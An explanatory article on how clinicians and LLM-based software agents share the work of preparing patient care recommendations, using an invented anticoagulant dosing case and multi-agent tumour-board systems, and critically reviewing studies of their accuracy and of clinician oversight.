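# How clinicians and software agents divide the work of preparing patient care recommendations

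## What software agents and clinicians each do when a recommendation is prepared

A patient care recommendation is a proposed diagnosis, test, treatment or follow-up for one patient that no one has acted on yet. Clinicians have long prepared these themselves, with help from colleagues, reference books and, since the 1970s, computers. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. For most of its history, it did one small job at a time, such as warning that two drugs interact. Programs that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do far more of the preparation. They interview patients, summarise records, suggest diagnoses and draft treatment plans. A licensed professional, called the overseeing clinician, then usually has the authority to approve, change or reject the result.

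The clinician's power over a recommendation depends on how much is still undecided when the draft arrives. Between a patient's complaint and a prescription, somebody has to collect facts, summarise them, list the possible diagnoses or treatments, check for conflicts, choose, tell the patient and follow up. A wrong fact collected at the start can determine the choice long before anyone knowingly makes it.

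### One patient, from record to follow-up

An invented patient, a man of 74, has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. He needs an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, but his kidneys, which clear part of each dose, are getting worse. Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient*, put the share cleared by the kidneys at about 80% for dabigatran, 50% for edoxaban, 35% for rivaroxaban and 27% for apixaban. A dose that suited him last year may therefore now build up in his blood.

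Software can fetch the man's record in seconds, but the record is incomplete and out of date. It holds two results for creatinine, a waste product that rises in the blood as the kidneys fail: 1.1 mg/dL fourteen months ago and 1.4 last week. It also lists one blood-pressure tablet and a weight of 78 kg, recorded two years ago. He has lost 8 kg since then, and he takes ibuprofen from the supermarket for a bad knee. A program that interviews him might learn about the ibuprofen, but somebody in the room has to weigh him. Gaps like this are common. In one study that Sorce and colleagues describe, 36% of patients had no recorded weight, so the researchers could not tell whether those patients' doses were right.

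Summarising means turning these facts into something a prescriber can use, here an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear creatinine. The standard formula for drug dosing is Cockcroft–Gault:

creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For women, the result is multiplied by 0.85. The US Food and Drug Administration's label for rivaroxaban, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), sets the dose for atrial fibrillation at 20 mg once a day if the result, calculated with the patient's actual weight, is above 50 mL/min, and 15 mg if it is 50 or below. The man's dose therefore depends on which numbers are used in the calculation.

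| Numbers used | Estimate | Rivaroxaban dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old creatinine (1.1), old weight (78 kg) | 65 mL/min | 20 mg |
| New creatinine (1.4), old weight (78 kg) | 51 mL/min | 20 mg |
| New creatinine (1.4), new weight (70 kg) | 46 mL/min | 15 mg |
| The laboratory's own kidney figure, used by mistake | 53 mL/min per 1.73 m² | 20 mg |

The last row is easy to get wrong. The drug trials used the Cockcroft–Gault equation to set their dose limits, but laboratories usually report an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which kidney specialists use to grade disease. The eGFR comes from a different equation, here the 2021 version of CKD-EPI. Sorce and colleagues report that swapping one equation for the other changes the dose in 4% to 34% of patients, depending on the drug.

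A language model should use a calculator for this sum rather than work it out itself. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers to clinical calculations from 64% to 4.8% for programs running on GPT models. Without such calculators, answers can vary widely. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six free chatbots three problems about antibiotic doses in critically ill patients with failing kidneys. The answers matched the doses in the research literature 63% of the time on average, and the same person asking the same chatbot again could get a daily dose several times larger. Those were the free models of summer 2025, and the drugs were not anticoagulants, so the percentages don't carry over to this man.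 The inconsistency is still a reason to use a formula, which gives him the same clearance every time.

Next, he needs two lists of possibilities. The first is a differential diagnosis, which ranks the conditions that could explain why his kidneys are declining: the ibuprofen, dehydration, an enlarged prostate blocking the flow of urine, or slow progression of an older disease. Software can write this list well, but identifying the cause takes an examination and perhaps a scan. The cause affects the dose, because the Cockcroft–Gault formula assumes a steady creatinine and is misleading when kidney function is changing fast. The second list is of possible treatments: the four drugs above and the older drug warfarin.

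Software is well suited to checking for conflicts, provided the medication list is correct. The apixaban label, also headed *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), lists aspirin, several kinds of antidepressant, and ibuprofen and related drugs among those that raise the risk of bleeding. A check against this man's record would find no conflict, because his ibuprofen isn't listed. Clinicians try to correct such lists through medication reconciliation, in which they compare every available list of a patient's drugs. In *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026) found 94 studies up to June 2024 that applied machine learning to this work. All 94 used it to help compile the list, two also used it to flag disagreements between lists, and none used it to try to resolve them.

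Someone then has to choose between apixaban and rivaroxaban. Apixaban looks better on paper. The US label halves the usual dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria (age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more), and for those taking certain drugs that raise apixaban levels in the blood, such as the antifungal ketoconazole. The patient takes no such drug and meets none of the criteria on any row of the table, so his dose would be 5 mg twice a day whichever weight the prescriber used. Studies also tend to find less bleeding with apixaban than with rivaroxaban, though Sorce and colleagues stress that most of this evidence is observational. But he lives alone, forgets his morning tablets, and would reliably take one pill with dinner, which favors rivaroxaban.

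Someone must also decide how much bleeding risk to accept in return for protection against clots. Sorce and colleagues cite a model from a trial of edoxaban in which moving from almost no drug in the blood to a high level raised the three-year chance of major bleeding from about 5% to 14%, and lowered the chance of stroke or a similar clot from about 5% to 2%. Software can set out those figures, but it can't decide for the patient whether a stroke is worse than a bleed, or by how much. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) sketch a program that plans treatment for this kind of patient. They list wrong doses and a poor grasp of the patient's preferences among its risks, and require a clinician to approve any treatment advice before it reaches the patient.

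Explaining a recommendation to a patient is partly a writing task. A patient taking a blood thinner, for example, has to know the signs of blood loss and that stopping the drug early raises his risk of a clot. A software agent can put this in plain words and answer his questions at any hour. The clinician can notice when he nods along without fully understanding.

The plan can go out of date during follow-up. Sorce and colleagues advise checking kidney function at least every six months, and more often if it is unstable. If his creatinine reached 2.6, his clearance would be about 25 mL/min. European labelling would then call for half his current apixaban dose. The US label would not, because he would still meet only one of its three criteria for dose reduction. Among 4,313 patients with advanced kidney disease who started apixaban, those on the higher dose had more bleeding (4.9 versus 2.9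 events per 100 person-years) and no fewer strokes or deaths. The comparison was not randomised, but it gives a clinician a reason to depart from a rule that software has applied correctly.

### Agents and teams of agents

A software agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools such as record searches. Researchers define the term differently. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: it works in steps whose results shape later steps, it calls on outside tools or databases, it keeps a memory of the task, or it coordinates several roles. A chatbot that only answers a typed medical question does not qualify. For the man with atrial fibrillation, an agent might fetch the creatinine result, find that the recorded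 weight is two years old, and ask a nurse for a new one before running the calculator.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents with separate roles that pass work to each other or check each other's work. This is the common design in research, and Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, found it in about 82% of 49 studies. A typical team has a record reader that extracts the creatinine, weight and drug list, and an evidence searcher that finds the current label and guideline. Specialist agents take the viewpoints of doctors such as a cardiologist and a kidney doctor. A safety checker looks for interactions and excessive doses, and a coordinator assigns the tasks and assembles the answer. Some systems arrange the roles in tiers, where junior agents propose, others look for harm, and a senior agent or a human doctor gives final approval. In others,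 agents of equal rank argue until they agree, sometimes with one agent assigned to dissent.

The extra agents can catch reasoning errors but are much less able to catch a wrong fact that they all rely on. If the record reader passes on an incorrect weight of 78 kg, the cardiologist agent, the kidney agent and the safety checker can all agree on a 20 mg dose, and the overseeing clinician receives what looks like a unanimous opinion. Xu and colleagues also warn that a team with a central coordinator depends heavily on it, and that improving individual components can make the whole system perform worse.

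Attempts to have software prepare care recommendations predate language models. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the mid-1970s, took a physician's answers to questions about a patient with a serious infection, applied hand-written rules and suggested antibiotics. The review *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* (2024) reports that MYCIN did better than physicians in tests but was held back by slow data entry, ethical concerns and the fact that few doctors had a computer. In the late 1980s the British scientist John Fox worked on the Oxford System of Medicine, a decision aid for family doctors, and later on PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines that a computer can carry out. Wyatt (2022), in *Recollections of John Fox*, traces Fox's ideas about autonomous agents back to the Oxford system. Fox and Subrata Das developed those ideas in the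 book *Safe and Sound* (2000), which describes agents that weigh options, commit to plans and reason explicitly about safety. Experts had to write the knowledge in these systems by hand, and somebody had to enter each patient's facts in a fixed form. A language-model agent can read untidy notes directly and work on problems for which nobody wrote a rule, but the same facts may no longer produce the same answer, and the reason for an answer is harder to trace.

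### Four stages of automation

Saying that an agent "helps with prescribing" doesn't specify which part of the work it has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action. Researchers still use these terms, including Tabja Bortesi and colleagues for their drug lists. For the anticoagulant patient, fetching the creatinine is acquisition. Calculating the clearance and checking for interactions are analysis. Narrowing five drugs to one drug and one dose is decision selection. Sending the prescription and telling the patient are both action, and follow-up starts the cycle again.

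Each stage can be automated to a different degree. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies the model's ten-point scale, which runs from a human doing everything to a machine acting alone. At level 4, the machine suggests an option and the human is free to choose another. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. In a clinic, the screen could show the same line at both levels, "rivaroxaban 20 mg once daily". If the clinician is called away and doesn't respond, the prescription goes out at level 6 but not at level 4.

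Most automation in medicine seems to sit in the early stages, but it can still affect the decision. In a small survey of radiation oncology, *ROECSG report* (2026), 41 of 68 AI users said that AI only automated tasks, 16 said that it informed the management of patients and three said that it drove decisions. These answers are people's impressions of their own practice. A clinician could honestly describe the clearance calculation as just a task, yet in this man's case it determines whether the dose is 15 or 20 mg. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The clinician who used to calculate the clearance now reads it, and may never see which weight was used.

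Fewer published agents cover the later stages. Vatsal and colleagues found no treatment planning or prescribing in about 59% of the studies they reviewed, and in about 92% an event such as a new blood result could not trigger the agent. An agent without such a trigger can prepare this man's first prescription when someone asks, but it will not detect in March that his creatinine has risen.

### Four ways to divide the work

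The stages describe what the software does. A clinic also has to decide when a clinician reviews its work, and four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

In the most familiar arrangement, called prior review, the agent drafts the recommendation and nothing reaches the patient or the pharmacy until a clinician approves it. The clinician can in principle change anything, but starts from a finished proposal and from facts that the agent selected. In the draft "clearance 51, rivaroxaban 20 mg", the dose matches the clearance, and only someone who asks about the weight will find the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or lack of warning without enough checking, makes clinicians less likely to ask. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping every version and edit, and using a standard checklist for drafts with serious consequences. For this patient, the useful item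 on such a checklist would be the date of each measurement.

The clinician can also decide first and have the agent check the decision. The doctor weighs the man, enters 70 kg and prescribes 20 mg out of habit, and the agent warns that the clearance is 46. The clinician has formed a view before seeing the agent's output, and can still override the warning. The agent's usefulness then depends on how often it interrupts. Dinc and Ardic warn of alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many warnings stop reading them. If the new weight never gets into the record, the agent gives no warning, and the clinician may mistake this for agreement.

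A third arrangement lets the agent act and hand over the exceptions. The hand-over is called escalation, and either a fixed rule or the agent's own doubt can trigger it. The legal article *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* (2024) separates such systems, which take the medical decision but ask for human input in certain cases, from software that merely assists. Suppose an agent renews the man's rivaroxaban and escalates whenever his clearance is 50 or below. With the old weight on file it calculates 51 and renews 20 mg. No clinician made a mistake here, because no clinician saw the case. Most of the medical judgement has moved into the escalation rule, and whoever writes that rule decides which patients get a doctor's attention. (Who answers in law for the result is a separate matter.)

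Finally, the agent can act first and a clinician can review a sample of cases afterwards. Xu and colleagues found no fully autonomous system among the 223 studies in their survey, but their search ended in October 2025, before Utah's experiments with prescription renewals. This retrospective review saves the most time but gives individual patients the weakest protection. Suppose an agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets ten wrong. A clinician who reads a random 5% of them has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing none of the ten. Reviewing a larger sample helps, as does selecting risky cases instead of sampling at random. Even then, the clinician finds the error after the patient has started on the tablets, so the review mainly benefits later patients.

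## Groups of agents that draft cancer treatment plans for tumour boards

A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who agree on a treatment recommendation for each cancer patient. Surgeons, radiologists, pathologists, radiotherapists and the oncologists who prescribe cancer drugs discuss the case together, because a treatment that seems right from the scan may be wrong given the biopsy or the patient's heart health. These meetings take up a lot of senior doctors' time, and many hospitals can't staff them. Several research groups have therefore built multi-agent systems modelled on the board, with an agent for each specialty and others to check the work and write it up. The agents draft a plan, which the real board is supposed to review before treatment begins.

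### From patient file to draft plan

*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for brain tumours step by step. An invented patient shows what each part does. She is 52 and has had surgery and radiotherapy for a glioma, a tumour that starts in the brain's supporting cells. Her new MRI scan shows a larger bright area than the last one. The tumour may be growing back, or the radiotherapy may have caused changes that look like growth. She probably needs a different treatment if the tumour is growing, but if it isn't, switching could take her off a treatment that works.

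The first agent, a timeline curator, turns a patient's file into a dated list of events. It records the date of a scan separately from the date of its report. If a pathologist has amended a report, the curator marks the old version as superseded without deleting it. Later agents can add conclusions to this shared record but can't alter the original documents.

Five specialist agents then read the parts of the record relevant to their jobs. They all run on the same language model but differ in their role prompts, written instructions that tell the model which job to do and what to leave alone. The radiology agent compares scans and may not recommend treatment. The neuropathology agent interprets the tissue, and the molecular agent interprets the genetic markers. In a step called retrieval, the guideline agent searches a store of guideline passages for those that fit the patient's age, condition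 and earlier treatment. It passes on the text with its version and date, so the advice depends less on what the model learned in training. The therapy planner turns the accepted findings into a ranked list of options.

The agents communicate through structured forms instead of chat. Each form has fields for a single claim, the evidence for it, the period it covers, a confidence level, any prerequisites, any conflicting claims and a proposed action. The forms go into a ledger that links every claim to its evidence. In this woman's case, "the bright area has grown" would link to two scans. "The tumour is progressing" and "this is an effect of radiotherapy" would both stay in the ledger as conflicting claims. A recommendation to change her treatment would depend on the claim that the tumour is progressing. The ledger gives a recommendation no more confidence than the lowest-confidence claim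 it depends on, and it doesn't allow a claim to serve, directly or through other claims, as evidence for itself.

A critic agent then works through a fixed list of challenges, including missing prerequisites, outdated sources, muddled dates, unsupported doses and false consensus. The specialist agent must answer with new evidence, narrow the claim, lower its confidence or pass the question to a human. Next, a safety governor labels each recommendation as supported, qualified, deferred or blocked. A treatment recommendation needs current guideline support, complete prerequisites and a monitoring plan. A chair agent then writes the note for the board, and it can't override a block or hide any remaining disagreement. In this woman's case, the agents would probably defer the change of treatment and ask the board whether the growth is real, which the doctors would have had to decide anyway.

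EvoMDT, another of these systems, rewrites its own prompts. According to *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), it has a knowledge base that puts different kinds of data into standard medical terms, a workflow of five agents, and a loop that adjusts the prompts after every task using the system's own feedback. *D2MDT* (2026), a paper on another simulated consultation, lists EvoMDT as a "self-evolving" system for several cancers. The loop means people don't have to tune the prompts by hand, but the system rates its own plan without data on how the patient did. If the underlying model has the wrong indication for a drug, the system can approve a plan containing that mistake and then reinforce it in the next prompt. A hospital would also have to track which version of the prompts it had tested, because the one in use could be different a week later.

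Other designers have tried to measure agreement among the agents. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) describes a system that tabulates the preferences of seven virtual board members and computes Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when all the members rank the options identically and close to 0 when their rankings have little in common. Seven copies of one model could score close to 1 and still favour a bad plan. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Precision oncology*, sketch a virtual board that also includes a "patient proxy" agent to represent the patient's values. This agent depends on someone having asked the patient about those values and recorded the answer.

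### How good the drafts are

Liu and colleagues tested TumorBoard on 360 cases assembled from public data and experts' case descriptions. None of the cases involved a patient awaiting treatment. Clinical authors decided in advance which actions were acceptable for each case. The main score, action F1, combines the share of the system's proposed actions that were acceptable with the share of the expected actions that it proposed. A score of 1 would mean that the system proposed every expected action and no unacceptable ones.

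| System | Action F1 | Harmful recommendations | Cost score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, one prompt | 0.612 | 14.2% | 0.18 |
| One agent with retrieval | 0.659 | 11.3% | 0.27 |
| One agent that also criticises its own plan | 0.694 | 9.1% | 0.43 |
| Team that chats freely | 0.708 | 8.7% | 0.72 |
| Team with a ledger but no governor | 0.741 | 6.8% | 0.78 |
| Full TumorBoard | 0.772 | 3.9% | 0.84 |

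Retrieval and self-criticism produced about half of the improvement in F1, before the work was split among agents. Splitting it among agents that communicated freely added only 0.014 to F1 and raised the cost score by two-thirds. The ledger and the governor then added about 0.03 each, so rules about evidence seem to have improved F1 more than adding agents did.

It is uncertain how much the governor contributes, though, because the paper gives two sets of figures for what should be the same system. In the comparison above, the team without a governor scores 0.741 and makes harmful recommendations in 6.8% of cases. When Liu and colleagues removed the governor from the full system in a second experiment, the score was 0.776 and the rate of harmful recommendations was 11.7%. By those second figures, the governor cuts harmful recommendations by 7.8 percentage points but doesn't otherwise improve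 the plans, and it needlessly defers another 4.3% of cases. The paper also describes the systems' budgets as equal, although their cost scores differ more than fourfold. It doesn't name the language model. The ranking of the systems is plausible, but the exact gaps between them deserve little weight.

The researchers also deliberately corrupted the inputs. When they made one specialist agent submit a confident false claim, 6.1% of recommendations were harmful. When they replaced a current guideline with an outdated version, 7.2% were harmful, the highest rate in these tests. The difference is small, but it makes sense because other agents can contradict one agent's false claim, whereas an outdated guideline misleads all of them.

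A single agent with good tools can also do much of this work. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, connected GPT-4 to programs that outline tumours on scans and detect genetic changes in tissue slides. They also gave it a calculator, web search, a database of cancer mutations and about 6,800 medical documents. They tested it on 20 simulated patients, mainly with cancers of the digestive system. For one patient, the agent outlined the tumour on two scans, calculated that it had grown 3.89-fold, looked up the mutations and then wrote its advice. Across all the cases, it made 56 of the 64 required tool calls.

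Four experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The researchers had listed 109 statements that good plans for these patients should contain. The agent's answers contained 95 of them (87.2%), against 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. These percentages measure how complete the answers were, not how many patients the agent got right. GPT-4 alone also lacked the tools to analyse the scans and slides, so the comparison mostly shows how much access to that evidence helps. Of the 245 paragraphs the agent wrote, the experts judged 16 wrong and another six harmful. Only 194 of its 257 references (about three-quarters) supported the statement they were attached to, so a board that relied on them without checking could be misled.

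### Whether several agents beat one

Suppose three agents each choose the right plan 85% of the time, and the draft follows the majority. The majority is right when all three agents are right or when exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

The team is therefore right about 94% of the time if the agents' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by another. If all three always make the same errors, the team stays at 85%, no better than a single agent. It can even do worse than a single agent. If every mistake were shared by exactly two of the three agents, those two would outvote the third each time, and the majority would be right in only 77.5% of cases.

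Agents share errors when they read the same wrong fact, as with the outdated weight in the anticoagulant example, or when the same model plays every role. Using models from different companies should help only partly, because those models often fail on the same questions too, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. They tested nine models, released between June 2025 and April 2026, on 2,005 cancer decisions. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centres, and 419 from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer. On 42.1% of the decisions, none of the nine models gave a correct answer.

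On the guideline questions, the nine models individually scored between 16% and 37%. All nine failed on the same 36% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 4%, the product of their nine failure rates.

The best single model solved 34.2% of the decisions. The share solved by at least one model rose to 45.3% with a second model, 50.7% with a third, and 57.9% with all nine. The last figure is an upper limit, because a real team would also have to recognise the right answer. If only one of the nine models were right, a majority vote could easily reject its answer.

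The shared failures cluster in decisions that move the patient to another section of the same guideline. For example, a woman with breast cancer who develops brain metastases now needs the section on the brain. On 77% of these items, all nine models failed, compared with 22% of items that asked which of several permitted treatments suited the patient. This is a problem for teams of specialist agents, because something has to decide which specialists to call before any of them can contribute.

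The 42.1% figure overstates the problem somewhat. For the colorectal patients, whatever the treating doctor had done counted as the correct answer, and journals prefer to publish unusual cases. The reference answers to the guideline questions are more reliable. Two oncologists checked 80 of the decisions that every model got wrong, nearly all of them guideline questions, and both judged the reference answer wrong in only two. Each model also answered in a single pass, without the searches and critics an agent system uses, and newer models may do better.

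Zhang and colleagues also found that the models differed widely in caution. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to a treatment or another step too early on about 21% of the guideline questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Neither had a higher overall score. If a model like these led a team, it could produce a firm plan even when the other agents had expressed uncertainty, and the board would then receive a recommendation when it needed a request for another test.

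Experiments that directly compare teams of agents with single agents have given mixed results. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had an agent act as a family doctor planning treatment for patients with several diseases. In one version, the agent worked alone, setting goals, looking for conflicts between drugs and writing a plan. In another, it could call in specialist agents to debate a conflict for up to five rounds. Overall, the single agent did as well as the team.

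But the study used only four cases. One patient resembles the man with atrial fibrillation in the previous section. This patient is 70, has kidney disease, and should switch from aspirin to an anticoagulant such as apixaban. Running on Qwen2.5, the single agent and the team each found five of the six expected actions and proposed no wrong ones. The team did much better in one other case, a man who needed lung surgery two months after getting a heart stent. A team running on a small Mistral model scored 5.5 out of 6 for completeness in that case, and the single agent scored 3. The team's discussion sometimes introduced inaccurate details. In an earlier version, every specialist agent proposed its own drugs at the start, and the merged plans included drugs the patients didn't need.

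Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, found a clearer benefit. They sorted 12 models into three councils of four, each with models from different developers, and gave them 100 written cases of eye disease. The models answered separately, then ranked all four anonymous answers, and a chair model wrote the final version. The council of leading commercial models got 95% of diagnoses right, compared with an average of 90.8% for its members, and 10% of its answers were harmful, compared with an average of 22.5%. The open-source council got 91% of diagnoses right, compared with an average of 83.2% for its members, and 22% of its answers were harmful, compared with 38.5%.

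Councils did not always beat the best single model a hospital could buy. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers in about 9% of cases, while its council did so in 16%. Each council also needed nine model calls per case, and the researchers didn't test what one good model could do with nine attempts. Two language models graded the answers, and they agreed only moderately about harm. Omissions alone explained 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% for single models. Misaghi and colleagues suspect that councils lose useful suggestions made by only one member when they deliberate.

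The two studies fit the arithmetic. Each of Wu's teams was one model in several roles, so its members probably shared most of their errors, while the eye councils mixed models with different training. Misaghi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which teams of models from several companies beat teams from a single company at diagnosing rare diseases. The comparison is loose, because the eye study used newer models and mostly tested diagnosis, which has one right answer. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* notes that less is known about whether teams of agents help with cancer treatment. On present evidence, mixing models from different companies seems more promising than giving one model more roles.

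### Agreement with real boards

A simpler kind of study gives a chatbot cases that a real board has discussed and measures concordance, the share of cases in which the two recommend the same thing. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards* (De la Torre-Trillo, Yáñez Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o this way on 98 cases from a hospital in southern Spain. The chatbot fully agreed with the board in 55 cases (56.1%). It was correct but incomplete in 23, mixed right and wrong advice in 18, and disagreed completely in two.

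Dogan, Bartin and colleagues (2025), in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, compared ChatGPT-4o with a Turkish board on 100 patients and reported a "high concordance rate of 76.4%". That figure is really Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance. Their own table shows that the board and the chatbot chose the same category for 84 patients. Given how often each of them chose each category, they would have agreed on about 32.2% by luck, which gives:

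kappa = (0.84 − 0.322) ÷ (1 − 0.322) = 0.764

The concordance was 84%, and the recommendations differed for 16 patients, not for the 23.6% that the paper discusses. The Spanish study has a similar discrepancy. Its kappa of 0.61 is higher than its raw agreement of 56.1%, which is impossible if both come from the same comparison, so the kappa must be based on a looser one.

ChatGPT's agreement rates of 84% in the Turkish study and 56.1% in the Spanish study are not directly comparable. The Turkish study sorted every recommendation into a few broad categories, such as "surgery" or "neoadjuvant treatment" (treatment before surgery), so two plans with different drugs could count as a match. The Spanish reviewers also ignored the details of drugs, surgical techniques and types of radiotherapy, but they checked whether the advice was complete. Their hospital sends mainly complex cases to the board,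 which would lower agreement further.

In Spain, ChatGPT fully matched the board in 60.5% of localised prostate cancers and 42.9% of metastatic ones, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. It often misjudged whether a patient had a high or low volume of metastases, which affects the choice of drugs. In Turkey, ten of the 16 disagreements were about whether to operate first or start with another treatment. For one patient with pancreatic cancer, the chatbot recommended surgery, but the board considered the tumour inoperable because it had invaded blood vessels. Radiologists had gone through the scans with the board during the meeting, whereas ChatGPT received written reports.

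Agreement also depends on when the board makes its decisions. Dogan and colleagues recount a study of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments before today's language models. The program's 2016 recommendations matched 73% of the decisions a breast cancer board had made between 2014 and 2016. When the board reviewed the disputed cases again in 2016, without seeing who had recommended what, it changed some of its decisions, and concordance rose to 93% with the software's answers unchanged.

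Concordance is an imperfect measure of quality because the program and the board can agree on a wrong plan or choose different plans that are both reasonable. De la Torre-Trillo and colleagues say that some of the disagreements they found were between reasonable plans. Concordance also gives a potentially fatal disagreement the same weight as a trivial one. A program could score well by agreeing with the board on every routine patient, yet be no help with the patients for whom the doctors called the meeting.

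### Drafts in front of a working board

Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026), in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, used software in the care of real patients and followed what happened to the plans it drafted. Their study covered 728 people with newly diagnosed cancer and involved four regional cancer hospitals in Ukraine, along with doctors at general and rural hospitals. The software converts the guideline, the patient's data and the doctor's question into a standard form. A language model then drafts a plan, and the same model, given a different prompt, scores the draft from 0 to 100% for its fit with the guideline and the patient. If the score is below 80%, the doctor gets an error message instead of a recommendation. Because the same model writes and checks the plan, it may well miss its own errors.

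The board decided alone for one group of patients, and the software decided alone for another. For a third group, the board and the software worked separately, and the board reconsidered any case on which they disagreed.

| | Board only | Software only | Board and software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients at the start | 226 | 206 | 147 |
| Minutes to prepare the case | 21.3 | 19.7 | 26.9 |
| Minutes to decide | 15.6 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
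| Diagnosis or plan changed by 1 month | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Diagnosis or plan changed by 6 months | 28% | 24% | 15% |

The combination looks best, since its plans needed the fewest changes. But the paper doesn't describe random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also excluded people over 60 and anyone with a relapse or another moderate or severe disease, which leaves out many of the patients for whom boards are most useful. A plan can change because a new scan arrives or the patient changes their mind, so a change doesn't always correct an error. The board also reviewed disputed cases a second time, which might have helped even without software.

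Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. In the combined group, 20 patients had a changed plan by six months, but only 19 had a change in diagnosis or plan. The preparation and decision times for that group sum to 31.8 minutes, but the paper reports 29.2. The paper names GPT-5.1 as the model, but OpenAI released it in November 2025, after the study period ended. The study suggests that a board can work with such software, but it can't show that patients benefited.

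If the times are roughly right, the software shortened the discussion but not the preparation, which took longest when the board and the software worked together. Somebody still had to gather the file and enter it. Cutting ten minutes of discussion per patient would help a board with many patients to review, but specialists also use the discussion to correct one another.

The remaining 149 patients each had a single doctor who used the software without a board. The 37 doctors were surgeons, gynaecologists and family doctors at general and rural hospitals. Before the study, all of them needed more than 30 minutes to settle on a cancer treatment plan. After six months, 23 of the 34 who remained needed 30 minutes or less. Drafts could help most in places like these, but these places also have the fewest people who could spot a bad draft. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan acknowledge that a doctor without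 colleagues to consult finds it much harder to judge the software's answers. They do not report whether this group's plans were later changed, so it is unclear whether the faster plans were any good.

In May 2025 Microsoft announced its healthcare agent orchestrator, a kit for building teams of agents that summarise a patient's history, interpret images, work out the cancer's stage, and search guidelines and clinical trials. Microsoft used tumour boards as its main example and named Stanford and Johns Hopkins among the institutions exploring the kit, though their interest is not evidence that the agents' drafts lead to better treatment.

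Whichever system prepares the draft, the board still does the work that it can't do well from the patient's file alone. Its radiologists look at the scans again rather than rely on the written report. Its surgeons judge whether they can remove the tumour, and its members know which drugs their hospital can obtain. The Turkish board sometimes departed from guidelines because a patient seemed unlikely to keep up with a treatment or because of concerns about quality of life. An agent can find every earlier scan of the woman with the glioma and quote the right guideline, but someone still has to ask her how she feels about waiting for another scan, and the board has to decide whether to wait or treat her now.

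## Experiments on doctors who receive AI advice

Most doctors who get advice from software read it alone, often between patients, whereas a tumour board has several specialists question a draft together. Many plans for medical AI rely on the lone doctor to catch the software's mistakes, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Researchers have tested this mostly with vignettes, written descriptions of patients for whom experts have agreed on good answers. Some doctors work with AI advice and others without it, or the same doctor answers before and after seeing it. In the most useful trials, researchers also score the AI alone, because a doctor with the last word can make its answers worse as well as better. So far, doctors with AI advice have usually done better than doctors without it, but no better than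 the AI by itself.

### Trials with recent models

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors on up to ten difficult kidney cases each. Three-quarters of the doctors were kidney specialists, and most worked in France. The researchers randomly assigned 44 to work without any help. The other 53 wrote down up to three diagnoses, read suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then change their answers. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's diagnoses in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

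Most of the gap between the assisted doctors and GPT-5 came from good advice that the doctors didn't take. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but the doctor ended up with the right answer in only 85. Bad advice did little damage, as only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor read a wrong suggestion. But if those 69 include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, doctors followed wrong advice at a higher rate than one in 69.

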